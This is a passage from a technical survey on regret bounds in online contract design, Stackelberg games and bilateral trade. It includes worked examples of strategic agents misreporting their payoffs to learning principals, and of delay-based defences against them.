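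The problem is still much harder than with one patient. Zhu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design*, note that the best possible regret for such offers is of order *T*^(2/3) in the worst case. A principal can reach this rate, ignoring logarithms, by trying a grid of payments. If the payments are *δ* apart, the best one on the grid loses at most about *δ* per round compared with the best payment overall, or *δT* in total. A bandit algorithm that compares the 1/*δ* payments loses about √(*T*/*δ*). The two losses are equal when *δ* is *T*^(−1/3). Over a million rounds, the principal would try 100 payments spaced 0.01 apart and have a regret of order 10,000.

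With one fixed patient, a single acceptance proves that the offer is high enough. In a changing population, the provider has to estimate an acceptance rate for each offer, which takes many rounds, because an acceptance shows only that one patient accepted.

### Learning from outcomes alone

If the provider sees only blood test results, it must base payment on them. Suppose a good test is worth 1 to the provider and a bad one is worth 0. A patient has a good test 20% of the time after taking few pills and 70% of the time after taking most of them. The extra discomfort of taking most of them is equivalent to losing 0.2 in income. If the provider pays *x* for a good test, taking most of the pills raises the patient's expected income by 0.5*x*, so the patient takes them once *x* reaches 0.4.

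At a payment of 0.40, the provider keeps 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.42 on average, but at 0.39 it keeps only 0.2 × 0.61 = 0.12. In the payment game, the provider would have seen the refusal at once. Here it sees only that good tests have become less common, and it needs a few dozen tests to be reasonably sure.

With two outcomes, the provider can guard against this drop by paying a little more for a good test. With five grades of test result, it isn't obvious which payments to raise, because raising one may lead the patient to an action the provider dislikes. Zhu and colleagues found that it is nearly safe to give the agent a small share of what the principal would otherwise keep from each outcome. If this makes the agent switch actions, the new action leaves at least as much for the two to divide, so the principal loses no more than about the extra share.

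They use this to cover the space of contracts with cones, each starting at a contract and pointing in its safe direction. Contracts inside a narrow cone do nearly as well as the one at its tip. With *m* possible outcomes and payments between 0 and 1, their regret bound is of order √*m* · *T*^(1−1/(2*m*+1)), ignoring logarithmic factors.

Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*, replace this with a sharp result. For any fixed number of outcomes *m* of at least 2, the best achievable worst-case regret is of order

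*T*^(*m*/(*m*+1))

up to logarithmic factors. The principal knows what each outcome is worth to it but nothing about the agent's actions, their costs or their effects, and the agent's type may change at random from round to round.

### From payments to payment differences

The patient's comparisons between actions don't change if the provider adds 0.1 to the payment for every test result, or if all private payoffs rise by the same constant. The provider therefore loses nothing by setting its smallest payment to zero, and only *m* − 1 differences between payments matter. Ai and colleagues prove this even for agents that break ties differently after such a shift.

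The next step uses the agent's choices under two contracts, *f* and *g*. Suppose the agent picks an action with outcome probabilities *p* and cost *c* under *f*, and one with probabilities *q* and cost *d* under *g*. Write *p* · *f* for the expected payment. Since each choice was the best available at the time,

*p* · *f* − *c* ≥ *q* · *f* − *d*  and  *q* · *g* − *d* ≥ *p* · *g* − *c*

Adding the two inequalities removes the costs and leaves (*p* − *q*) · (*f* − *g*) ≥ 0. With two outcomes, this means a larger payment for a good test never makes good tests rarer. The inequality also holds for averages over many types, so it still holds when the population changes. The principal here has an advantage over the leader in Bollini and colleagues' model, who sees the follower's action but not how the follower's payoff depends on the commitment. The principal sees outcome frequencies, which measure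 how quickly the agent's expected payment rises with each part of the contract.

Ai and colleagues then search over a new quantity instead of over payments. With two outcomes, it is

*z* = *x* + *Q*(*x*)

where *x* is the payment difference and *Q*(*x*) is the resulting probability of a good test. In the example, a payment of 0.39 gives *z* = 0.59 and a payment of 0.40 gives *z* = 1.10. Two contracts that looked almost identical are now far apart. In general, if two contracts have similar values of *z*, both their payments and their outcome probabilities must be similar, and so must the principal's profits.

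The principal doesn't know *Q*, so it can't calculate *z* for a contract. Instead, it picks a target value of *z* and adjusts the payment until the contract's *z* matches the target. With two outcomes, the next payment equals the target minus the share of good tests so far, apart from a small correction in early rounds and the limits on payments.

With a target of 1.10, the payment settles near 0.40 and 70% of tests are good. With a target of 1.05, the payment stays around 0.40 but sometimes falls just below it, so the patient takes the pills in about 90% of weeks and 65% of tests are good. This error of 0.05 in the target lowers the provider's average profit from 0.42 to about 0.39, whereas paying 0.01 too little in every round would lower it by 0.30.

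The full algorithm uses a bandit method to choose which target to try next from a grid. A grid with spacing *ε* has about *ε*^(−(*m*−1)) points. The spacing adds *εT* to the regret, and comparing the points adds about √(*T* · *ε*^(−(*m*−1))). Setting *ε* to *T*^(−1/(*m*+1)) balances these two terms and gives the stated rate.

The table ignores constants and logarithms.

| Outcomes | Sharp rate | At a million rounds | Zhu and colleagues' upper bound |
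|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | *T*^(2/3) | 10,000 | 63,000 |
| 3 | *T*^(3/4) | 31,600 | 139,000 |
| 5 | *T*^(5/6) | 100,000 | 285,000 |
| 10 | *T*^(10/11) | 285,000 | 518,000 |

A provider that splits its test results into more grades may be able to write a better contract, but in the worst case it will take longer to find that contract. Ai and colleagues measure only this extra time. They also assume that the principal sees which outcome occurred, not just its own profit.

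### Why no principal can learn faster

The proof of the lower bound also hides a good contract, but in a less extreme way. Ai and colleagues start with an agent from whom the principal can earn at most a known profit. They then very slightly lower the cost of one of the agent's actions, which changes the agent's behaviour only within a small region of contracts. In that region, the principal can earn about *ε* more than before.

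This region could be in any of about *ε*^(−(*m*−1)) separate places. Even in the right place, the outcome frequencies change so little that the principal needs about 1/*ε*² rounds to notice, so checking every place takes about *ε*^(−(*m*+1)) rounds. If *T* is no larger than this, the principal may miss the improvement and lose *ε* in most rounds, for a total loss of about *T*^(*m*/(*m*+1)).

These cases use only one type of agent, so a fixed agent is as hard to learn about as a changing population, up to logarithmic factors. But the number of actions in these cases grows with *T*, so an agent with a small, fixed set of actions may be easier to learn about.

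The construction repairs an earlier one by Zhu and colleagues, which gave a lower bound of order *T*^(1−1/(*m*+2)). For two outcomes this is *T*^(3/4), which contradicts the new upper bound of *T*^(2/3). Ai and colleagues explain that *m* includes every outcome in the main text of the earlier paper, but excludes the outcome worth nothing in the appendix that proves the bound. Counting every outcome in both places gives the correct exponent, *m*/(*m*+1).

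The earlier proof still fails for more than two outcomes. Its hidden action carries a small discount that must make up for the agent's total loss across all the payment differences, but the proof applies the full discount to each difference separately. With four outcomes, the losses can add up to three times the discount, in which case the agent picks a different action. Ai and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the hidden region by the total loss.

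### Agents with only two actions

*Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) studies an agent that either works or shirks. The principal knows how each choice affects the outcomes and how much effort it takes, but not what a unit of effort costs the agent. A provider might be in this position if clinical trials had shown how the drug changes test results and the only unknown were how much the patient dislikes taking it.

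The contract affects a patient's choice only through how much more the patient expects to earn by taking the pills. Patients whose discomfort is below this amount take them. The provider therefore searches for a single threshold and, for each candidate, uses its knowledge of the outcomes to find the cheapest contract that achieves it.

Regret is of order *T*^(2/3) when an adversary chooses the sequence of types, however many outcomes there are. No algorithm can achieve a lower power of *T*, even if the types are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. With one fixed type, the best possible regret is about √*T*. In that case, the principal uses a halving search, repeats each test enough times to judge the agent's effort from the outcomes, and then commits to a contract slightly more generous than its estimate requires.

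With action feedback, the search for a fixed agent's minimum incentive adds only about log *T* to regret. Outcomes are less informative, and a rough calculation suggests why. If effort raises the chance of a good result by 0.01, the principal needs around 10,000 rounds to detect the difference. Getting the wrong effort can add about 0.01 to regret in each of those rounds, for a total of 100, the square root of the number of rounds.

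Other restrictions on the agent's behaviour also help, but the published rates can be misleading. *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* (2024) shows that if effort has diminishing returns and all agents are identical, the number of samples needed for a nearly optimal contract grows only polynomially. Poiani and colleagues report two regret bounds from related work:

- For an agent with *n* actions, Bacchiocchi and colleagues obtain a bound of order *m*^*n* · *T*^(4/5). With five outcomes, this has a smaller power of *T* than the general rate of *T*^(5/6). But with three actions the factor *m*^*n* is 125, and the bound exceeds *T* until *T* reaches about 30 billion.
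- Chen and colleagues assume diminishing returns and that more effort makes better outcomes more likely. Their bound is of order *m*^(11/21) · *T*^(20/21). The general rate has a smaller power of *T* unless there are at least 20 outcomes.

### Seeing the agent's whole type

In *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts*, Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2024) consider a principal that learns each agent's full type after the round, including the cost of every action and its effect on the outcomes. This is far more than the principal learns from the label in Bollini and colleagues' model. The provider would learn how much the patient disliked each treatment plan and how well each would have worked.

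A principal with full type feedback doesn't need to experiment, because it can calculate how every past agent would have responded to any contract. It can then offer the contract that would have earned the most so far. Its regret is at most of order √(*mT* log *T*), compared with *T*^(*m*/(*m*+1)) when it sees only outcomes. Full type feedback ranks above outcome feedback in Blackwell's sense, because the principal could recreate outcome feedback by working out the agent's choice and drawing a random outcome.

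With five outcomes, a principal needs on the order of 500 rounds to bring its average loss down to 0.1 if it sees full types, and on the order of a million if it sees only outcomes. These figures ignore constants and logarithms. Dütting and colleagues made a similar comparison using Zhu and colleagues' lower bound, and that comparison still holds after the correction.

They conclude that the population of agents is fairly easy to learn about, and that the main difficulty is finding out what each hidden action does. Ai and colleagues' results support this, since their lower bound needs only one agent type. Poiani and colleagues' results also support it, since their principal knows the effects of both actions and its regret doesn't depend on *m*. But their agent also has only two actions, which may explain part of the improvement.

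Dütting and colleagues prove that, even with full type feedback, no finite number of observed types guarantees a nearly optimal contract when payments can be arbitrarily large and there are at least three outcomes.

### Seeing average profit

A linear contract pays the agent a fixed share of the principal's revenue. In the three-action example from the survey by Dütting and colleagues, the hidden actions bring the principal 0, 4 and 6 on average and cost the agent 0, 1 and 2. With a share of 25%, the agent is willing to take the second action and the principal keeps 3. With 24%, the agent does nothing and the principal gets 0. With 26%, the principal keeps 2.96. As with a single payment, the principal loses much more by setting the share slightly too low than by setting it slightly too high.

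Zhu and colleagues show that a principal that sees only outcomes has regret of order *T*^(2/3) with linear contracts, up to logarithmic factors. If the principal sees full types, *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* gives a regret bound of order √(*T* log *T*).

Dütting, Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang studied a third case in 2023. As Poiani and colleagues report, the principal in this case sees its exact expected profit from the contract it offered, instead of one random outcome. Its regret with linear contracts is at most of order log log *T*, which grows very slowly, from about 1.9 at a thousand rounds to 3.0 at a billion.

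This principal learns nothing directly about the agents' payoffs, yet its bound is much lower than the one for full types, because the expected profit it sees already averages over the whole population. A principal that sees full types still has to estimate from a sample how common each type is. For linear contracts, then, most of the regret under outcome feedback comes from noise in the principal's own results. A provider could reduce this noise by offering the same contract to thousands of patients at once and averaging the results.

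### Brokers who care about both sides' payoffs

So far, the principal has cared about agents' payoffs only because they affect its own, but a broker that wants to create as much value as possible also cares about them directly. In *Bilateral Trade*, Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2021) study a broker that posts one price to a seller and a buyer in each round. They trade if the price is at least the seller's valuation and at most the buyer's. The gain from a trade is the buyer's valuation minus the seller's, and regret is the total gain from the best fixed price minus the broker's total gain.

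They compare two kinds of feedback. Under full feedback, the broker learns both valuations after the round. Under what they call realistic feedback, it learns only whether each side accepted the price. With valuations that come at random from a fixed distribution, the best rates are as follows:

| What the broker sees | Assumptions about valuations | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both valuations | None beyond a fixed distribution | √*T* |
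| Accept or refuse | Independent, and not concentrated on particular values | *T*^(2/3) |
| Accept or refuse | Only one of these two conditions | *T* |

The second condition formally requires bounded densities. Without it, one narrow price range might account for nearly all the trade. For example, in every pair that can trade, the seller might value the good just below 0.437 and the buyer just above it. A broker that sees valuations finds this range after one such pair, but one that sees only refusals could search for a very long time.

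Independence matters because the broker can't tell from a trade how much the two sides gained. A seller with a valuation of 0.2 and a buyer with a valuation of 0.8 both accept a price of 0.5, and so do a pair at 0.49 and 0.51, although the first pair gains 30 times as much. If the valuations are independent, the broker can calculate the average gain from acceptance rates at many prices. For example, the average amount by which buyers' valuations exceed 0.5 equals the area under their acceptance curve above that price. The broker can do the same calculation for sellers, and independence allows it to combine the two.

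If buyers' and sellers' valuations are linked, their separate acceptance rates don't show whether eager sellers tend to meet eager buyers. More rounds can't reveal this, so the broker may keep choosing the wrong price.

According to *A Regret Analysis of Bilateral Trade* (2021), an adversary that chooses the valuations can force regret proportional to *T* even if the broker sees those valuations (full feedback). *An α-regret analysis of Adversarial Bilateral Trade* (2022) therefore uses an easier benchmark, half the gain of the best fixed price. Against this benchmark, a broker that posts a single price has regret of order √*T* with full feedback, but its regret is still proportional to *T* if it sees only whether each side accepted.

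### When payoff readings are noisy

Exact valuations help the broker a great deal. Bai and colleagues found a gap between the true value of a commitment and any estimate of it, which shows that noisy payoff readings can be less useful than a single observed choice.

Suppose a leader has a safe action that always gives it 0.5. If the leader takes the risky action instead, the follower chooses between two responses, worth 0.500 and 0.501 to the follower. One response gives the leader 1 and the other gives it 0. If each reading of the follower's payoff is 0 or 1 at random, then after 10,000 readings of each response, each average has a standard error of 0.005, five times the difference the leader needs to detect. The leader can hardly tell which response the follower prefers, so whichever action it takes, it may get 0.5 less than the other action would have given it.

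A few million readings would settle this case, but a smaller difference would cause the same problem even with that many. Bai and colleagues prove that for every sample size and every algorithm, there is a game with two actions on each side in which, with probability at least one third, the leader's choice is at least 0.5 worse than the best one. Their leader assumes that followers break ties against it, but similar results hold if followers break ties in its favor.

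They also work out how well the leader can do with noisy readings. The gap at *ε* is how much the leader's best guaranteed payoff falls if the follower may choose any response within *ε* of its best, instead of only the best. In the example, if the follower's favourite is the response that gives the leader 1, the gap is 0.5 for any *ε* of at least 0.001 and zero below that. With *A* leader actions and *B* follower actions, about *AB*/*ε*² readings are enough to get within *ε* plus the gap of the best value, and no method can do much better. The leader does this by planning for whichever response is worst for it among those that might be the follower's best.

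If the follower's favourite response always beats the second best by a clear margin, the gap disappears once *ε* is below that margin. The leader can then get as close as it likes to the best value by taking more readings.

A leader that watched the follower respond to the risky action just once would know what to do.

### Comparing the rates

The rates below ignore logarithmic factors and most constants. Unless marked otherwise in the table, they apply to types or valuations drawn at random from a fixed distribution.

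| Setting | What the principal sees | Rate | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader and changing followers (Bollini and colleagues) | Action | Exponential in payoff bits | Payoffs unknown; worst case |
| The same | Action and type label | √*T* | Payoffs unknown; few leader actions |
| Leader and changing followers (Harris and colleagues) | Action | At most *T*^(2/3) | All types' payoffs known |
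| The same | Action and type | At most √*T* | All types' payoffs known |
| One payment, changing agents (Zhu and colleagues) | Accept or refuse | *T*^(2/3) | Minimum incentives unknown |
| Contract on *m* outcomes (Ai and colleagues) | Outcome | *T*^(*m*/(*m*+1)) | Actions and their effects unknown |
| The same contracts (Dütting and colleagues) | Full type | At most √(*mT*) | Bounded payments |
| Two hidden actions (Poiani and colleagues) | Outcome | *T*^(2/3); √*T* for one fixed type | Effects of actions known; *T*^(2/3) holds for adversarial types |
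| Linear contract (Zhu and colleagues) | Outcome | *T*^(2/3) | Actions and their effects unknown |
| Linear contract (Dütting and colleagues) | Full type | At most √*T* | Share between 0 and 1 |
| Linear contract (Dütting, Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang) | Exact expected profit | At most log log *T* | No noise in the principal's results |
| Broker between two traders (Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues) | Both valuations | √*T* | Fixed distribution |
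| The same | Accept or refuse | *T*^(2/3) or *T* | *T*^(2/3) needs independence and bounded densities |
| Leader and one follower (Bai and colleagues) | Noisy payoffs of both sides | *AB*/*ε*² samples, up to a gap | Learner chooses which action pairs to sample |

The fairest comparisons are between rows for the same setting. For example, the three rows for linear contracts have the same benchmark, the best single share for the population. Poiani and colleagues' *T*^(2/3) and Ai and colleagues' *T*^(5/6) with five outcomes are both for principals who see only outcomes, so better feedback doesn't explain the first result's advantage. Poiani and colleagues' principal knows what the actions do and faces an agent with only two actions.

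Some rows measure different things. Bai and colleagues count the samples needed before a single decision, so bad actions taken while sampling don't count against the leader. The broker's regret includes the traders' gains, while every other regret in the table counts only the principal's or leader's own payoff. In the first row, the number of rounds grows along with the precision of the payoffs, so the rate doesn't describe how regret grows over time in a fixed game.

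## Agents who hide their payoffs from a learning principal

Most of the results so far assume that the agent takes whichever arm is best for it in the current round. An agent that expects the principal to learn from its choices may do better by refusing an offer that would benefit it now, because the refusal can raise later offers.

### Acting on pretended payoffs

Dogan and colleagues' policy relies on the agent choosing sincerely, but they point out that an agent could make up a false list of payoffs before the first round and base every choice on it. They give an example with three arms.

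| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal's reward | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Agent's true payoff | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum incentive | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Principal's net reward | −3 | 8 | 1 |
| Agent's pretended payoff | 0 | 4 | 9.5 |
| Apparent minimum incentive | 9.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Principal's apparent net reward | −8.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

A sincere agent takes arm 2 without payment, so the principal keeps 8 and the agent gets 4. An agent acting on the pretended payoffs takes arm 3 whenever the principal offers nothing, which leaves the principal with 2. The principal can do slightly better by paying 5.5 for arm 2 in every round, which leaves it with 2.5 and raises the agent's total to 4 + 5.5 = 9.5.

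The principal cannot detect this agent's pretence by observing its actions, because the agent responds to every offer exactly as someone with real payoffs of 0, 4 and 9.5 would. The regret bounds for sincere agents still hold, but they now limit regret relative to the best scheme for the pretended payoffs, which earns 2.5 a round. After 1,000 rounds the principal may have almost no regret by that measure, although it has paid about 5,500 for something the agent would have done for nothing.

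### How much an agent can extract

The lie works only while the principal would rather pay than let the agent take arm 3. Suppose the agent acts as if arm 3 were worth 10.5. The principal would then have to pay 6.5 to get the agent to choose arm 2, which would leave the principal with 1.5. It gets 2 from arm 3 without paying anything, so it offers no incentive. To stay consistent, the agent has to keep choosing arm 3, and it gets 3 a round instead of the 4 it would have earned by being honest.

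The agent therefore has to know the principal's rewards, and how the principal's policy turns choices into payments, to get the most out of the lie. Dogan and colleagues think agents rarely know this much, and conclude that most are unlikely to earn more than the minimum rent. That seems right for the largest possible lie, but a smaller lie requires less knowledge. An agent that knows only that the principal values arm 2 at least 3 more than arm 3 can safely pretend to prefer arm 3 by just under 3, and collect that amount every round.

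Bidders in auctions face a similar problem. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2020) surveys how strategic bidders can manipulate sellers who learn from past bids, for example to lower the reserve price, the lowest price a seller will accept. *Robust Stackelberg buyers in repeated auctions* (2019) gives bidders simple strategies against sellers who first explore and then exploit what they have learned, and adapts these strategies to how much the bidders know.

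In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) study a leader who cannot pay the follower and learns by watching its responses. By responding as if it had different payoffs, the follower can steer the leader to any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, which is the most the leader can guarantee itself however the follower responds. The follower can also efficiently compute which payoffs are best to fake.

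In one example, the leader chooses top or bottom and the follower chooses left or right. The leader gets 1 if they choose top and left, and 0 otherwise. Left gives the follower 0 against top and 1 against bottom, while right always gives it 0.1. A leader that knows these payoffs plays top 90% of the time, the most it can without making the follower prefer right. The leader then gets 0.9 on average and the follower gets 0.1. If the follower instead behaves as if right were worth 0.99, the leader learns to play top only 1% of the time, so the follower gets 0.99 and the leader gets 0.01.

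The same reasoning gives a limit for the payment game. A principal that never pays gets at least the reward from its worst arm, which is 1 in the example of Dogan and colleagues. An agent can push the principal's net reward almost that low by pretending to favour arm 1. If the agent claims payoffs of 10.9, 4 and 3 for arms 1, 2 and 3, the principal pays 6.9 for arm 2 and keeps 1.1. Dogan and colleagues' formulation stops at a payment of 6 because it compares arm 2 with an unpaid arm 3, which an agent that claimed to favour arm 1 would not take. The bigger lie also requires the agent to give up more, because it has to take arm 1, which is worth nothing to it, whenever the principal offers nothing.

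Dogan and colleagues suggest that a principal with more prior knowledge might avoid the extra rent, for instance if it knew the agent's payoffs but not which arm each belonged to. In the example, this would help only partly. If the principal knew that the payoffs were 0, 3 and 4 in some order, the agent could not claim 9.5 for any arm, but it could still act as if arm 1 were worth 4 and arm 2 were worth 0, and collect 4 a round.

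### What payoff feedback would reveal, and when

Suppose the principal can also see the agent's exact payoff from the arm it chooses. Each time the agent takes arm 2, the principal sees a payoff of 4, which matches the pretended list. A principal that has settled on paying 5.5 for arm 2 could observe these payoffs indefinitely without noticing anything wrong. The lie is about arm 3, so the principal can detect it only when the agent plays arm 3 and gets 3 instead of 9.5.

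Even then, the principal also needs a reading from arm 2. From the agent's choices, the principal can tell only that arm 3 seems to be worth 5.5 more than arm 2, so a payoff of 3 from arm 3 would also fit an agent for whom arm 2 was worth −2.5. One reading from each arm rules out that possibility.

The agent has no good way to avoid the test. It claims to prefer arm 3, so it should take arm 3 whenever the principal offers nothing. If it does, its payoff reveals that the claim is false, and if it takes arm 2 instead, its choice reveals the same thing. Dogan and colleagues' policy begins by getting the agent to play each arm once, so with exact payoff feedback the principal would see payoffs of 0, 4 and 3 in the first three rounds. With action feedback, those rounds would show only that the largest permitted incentive is enough to get the agent to play each arm.

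Noise makes a lie take longer to detect. Suppose the patient from the running example pretends that half the medicine is 0.2 worse than it really is, and the provider's weekly readings have a standard deviation of 0.5. The provider would need about 50 readings from each of the first two arms before the lie was twice the standard error of the difference between their averages. The patient would also have to exaggerate how bad nearly all the medicine is, or the provider would switch to paying for that instead.

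The readings must also come from somewhere other than the agent. Birmpas and colleagues show that a follower can still deceive a leader that asks for its payoffs directly, because the follower can answer from its pretended list. A provider that relies on a questionnaire has the same problem, but a sensor that the patient cannot influence would avoid it.

### The ratchet effect

Economists studied the motive for such deception long before the work on bandits. In planned economies, a factory that exceeded its target could expect the target to ratchet up the next year, so managers had a reason to produce less than they could. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole modelled this in 1985 with a planner who revises a firm's incentive scheme after seeing its output. In 1988, Laffont and Tirole modelled a regulator who cannot commit to future contracts and buys from a firm that alone knows its costs.

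The provider with two groups of patients faces the same difficulty. Ordinary patients need an incentive of 0.3 to take half their medicine, and tolerant ones need 0.1. Suppose treatment lasts two weeks, and the provider offers 0.1 in the first week to find out who is tolerant.

A tolerant patient who accepts 0.1 in the first week gains nothing, since it only makes up for the discomfort. The provider then knows the patient is tolerant and offers 0.1 again, so the patient gains nothing in the second week either. A tolerant patient who refuses also gains nothing in the first week, but the provider takes them for an ordinary patient and offers 0.3 in the second, which gives them a rent of 0.2. Tolerant patients therefore refuse the first offer, and the provider doesn't learn which patients are tolerant.

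To make acceptance worthwhile, the provider would have to pay the future rent in advance, so the first offer would be 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. But ordinary patients accept 0.3 too, so acceptance no longer separates the groups. With ten more weeks to come, the first offer would have to be 2.1. An ordinary patient could accept it, refuse the later offers of 0.1 and still make a large net gain. Laffont and Tirole call this strategy "take the money and run". They prove that when the firm's cost can lie anywhere in a range, no first contract can make every type of firm reveal itself.

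The provider can separate the groups if patients care little about the future. Suppose a payoff next week is worth *γ* times as much to the patient as the same payoff now, a payoff in two weeks *γ*² times as much, and so on. In a long treatment, the future rent is worth 0.2*γ*/(1 − *γ*) to a tolerant patient. An offer can attract tolerant patients without attracting ordinary ones only if this is less than 0.2, so *γ* must be below one half. Few patients are likely to discount the future that heavily from one week to the next. A later section covers laboratory tests of whether real people hold back in this way.

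### Linear regret against patient agents

Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, study the same motive when a seller starts out knowing nothing about what the buyer will pay. Each round, the seller, who is the principal, posts a price to the same buyer, who accepts or refuses. The buyer's private value for the good corresponds to the agent's private payoff.

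Suppose the buyer values the good at 0.5 but accepts only prices below 0.01. A standard bandit algorithm will soon learn to charge just under 0.01. Its regret, as usually defined, is small because no other fixed price would have earned more from this buyer. Amin and colleagues therefore define strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer. The seller's strategic regret here is about 0.49 a round.

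The buyer's horizon, the sum of the weights the buyer puts on all *T* rounds, limits how well the seller can do. For a discount factor of *γ* in a long game, the horizon is about 1/(1 − *γ*). Amin and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, there is a value of the good for which the seller's strategic regret is at least one twelfth of the buyer's horizon. A buyer who does not discount has a horizon of *T*, so the seller's worst-case regret grows in proportion to *T*. Over 10,000 rounds, it is at least 833.

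The proof turns the repeated game into a single sale:

1. Take any pricing algorithm and work out how a buyer with each possible value would best respond to it over the whole game.
2. Ask a new buyer to state a value. Pick one round of the corresponding game at random, giving each round a probability proportional to its discount weight, and apply that round's price and decision.
3. The buyer has no reason to lie, because the response for its true value was already the best it could do in the repeated game.
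4. In a single sale, no seller can capture almost all of every buyer's value. A seller that charges 0.5, for instance, gets nothing from a buyer with a value of 0.49 and only half the value of a buyer with a value of 1.

A seller facing a fully patient buyer therefore gains no more from repeated rounds than it would by treating each round as a separate sale. It can still soon get a good estimate of the buyer's value if it draws its prices at random and never adjusts them, because the buyer then has no reason to lie. But the buyer would have behaved differently if it had known that the seller would use the estimate.

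An impatient buyer is easier for the seller to deal with because they give less weight to later savings. In one of Amin and colleagues' algorithms, the seller starts at a price of 1 and lowers it only after a refusal, by about 1% each time if there are 10,000 rounds. A buyer who values the good at 0.5 weighs the loss from refusing once more against a 1% saving in all later rounds.

| Buyer | Price at which it starts to accept | Seller's regret over 10,000 rounds |
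|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 0.50 | 50 |
| *γ* = 0.9 | 0.46 | 480 |
| *γ* = 0.99 | 0.25 | 2,500 |

When buyers' values vary from round to round, Amin and colleagues have the seller explore for longer than accurate estimation requires. Each round of lying during exploration costs the buyer money, so a longer exploration phase makes misleading the seller more expensive.

### Using information late

A buyer who lies gives up something now to get better prices later. If the seller waits before using what it learns, those prices arrive later still and are worth less to the buyer. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) turns this delay into a general method.

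Suppose the principal ignores each choice for *D* rounds and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Everything the agent can still influence is then worth at most *γ*^*D*/(1 − *γ*) to it today, so it will never give up more than that in the current round. To keep the sacrifice below *ε*, the principal needs a delay of

*D* = *H* log(*H*/*ε*), where *H* = 1/(1 − *γ*)

rounded up. The table uses an *ε* of 0.01 and adds Amin and colleagues' lower bound for comparison.

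| Discount factor | Horizon *H* | Regret a seller cannot avoid | Delay needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 | 11 rounds |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.8 | 70 rounds |
| 0.99 | 100 | 8.3 | 922 rounds |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 83 | 11,513 rounds |

With weekly payments, a delay of 922 rounds is almost 18 years.

The delay makes the agent nearly sincere, but it may still lie when lying lowers its payoff by less than *ε*. The principal therefore needs an algorithm that tolerates small errors. Haghtalab and colleagues adapt the halving search to do this for a buyer with a fixed value, and their method also works for a patient with a discount factor of 0.9.

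1. The provider knows that the minimum incentive for arm 2 is between 0 and 1, and offers 0.5. It sets *ε* to a quarter of the range, or 0.25.
2. The patient accepts. A provider facing a sincere patient would conclude that the minimum incentive is at most 0.5. This provider allows for a lie and concludes only that it is at most 0.75.
3. For the next 37 weeks, the provider pays an amount that is certain to be enough, and ignores how the patient responds.
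4. It then offers 0.375, with *ε* now at 0.19. The true minimum is 0.3, so refusing would cost the patient only 0.075, and the patient might do it. The provider would then conclude that the minimum incentive is at least 0.19, which is still true.

Each test removes a quarter of the range instead of half, so the provider needs about 32 tests to reach a precision of 1/10,000, compared with 14 for a sincere patient. The waits get longer as the search becomes more precise, but the overpayments during them shrink faster. In the pricing problem, total regret is at most of order log *T* + *H* log *H*. Amin and colleagues' lower bound is *H*/12, so no method can make regret depend much less on the buyer's patience.

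A cruder approach works with any bandit algorithm. The principal runs *D* copies of it in rotation, so each copy acts only once every *D* rounds. This can multiply the regret by *D*, whereas a well-designed schedule often adds only a term that depends on the agent's patience.

The principal may not know how patient the agent is. For pricing and for security games, in which a defender assigns guards to targets, Haghtalab and colleagues have the principal run several searches at once, with delays of 2, 4, 8 and so on. The searches with short delays may produce false answers, so when results conflict, the principal drops the searches with the shortest delays until the rest agree.

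### Learning from reported types

*Learning to Lead* applies delay to a principal that sees neither the agent's action nor its payoff. The agent's type changes at random from round to round, as when a patient has good and bad weeks. Each round has four steps:

1. The principal publishes a menu with one line for each possible type. Each line gives the probabilities with which the principal will take its own actions, such as phoning the patient, sending a nurse or doing nothing.
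2. The agent learns its type for the round and reports a type, which may be false.
3. The principal draws an action from the line for the reported type, and the agent responds with a hidden action.
4. The principal sees its own reward.

The agent knows the principal's algorithm and both sides' payoffs, but the principal doesn't know either side's payoff function or how much the agent discounts the future.

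A report amounts to a choice from the menu. A patient who reports a bad week shows only that they prefer the option tied to that report to the others. From many reports, the principal can learn which sets of preferences occur, but not which type has which set. It doesn't need to know, because it can publish a menu that suits every set and let the agent choose.

**Delay.** After a menu it wants to learn from, the principal repeats that menu or publishes a neutral one, in which every action is equally likely. This delay grows with the length of the game, so for any fixed discount factor it eventually becomes long enough to deter lying. In a game of a million rounds, the delay is 81 rounds. If the agent's discount factor is 0.9, everything after the delay is worth about 0.002 of a present round to the agent. If it is 0.99, the later rounds are still worth about 44 present ones, so the agent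 can still gain by lying.

**Sector tests.** Suppose the principal has three actions. Without payments, the level and scale of the agent's payoffs don't affect its choices, so each type's preferences reduce to a direction on a circle. The principal publishes three lines, each giving the actions nearly equal probabilities but leaning slightly towards one of three neighbouring directions. The agent picks the line that leans closest to its own direction. If it ever picks the middle line, some type's direction must lie in the sector around that line's direction.

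The principal repeats the menu until even rare types have probably appeared. It then splits each sector that contains a type and tests both halves. Ten splits narrow half a circle to a sector of less than 0.2 degrees. With more than three actions, each type has several angles. The algorithm estimates one angle at a time for all types and then works out which angles belong to the same type.

A small error in these estimates of the agent's preferences could lead a type to prefer a line meant for another type, and the principal's reward might then fall sharply, as it does when a payment is slightly too low. The principal therefore considers only menus in which every type would strictly prefer its own line under all the preferences that still fit its estimates. Among these menus, it picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of its own reward, as UCB does.

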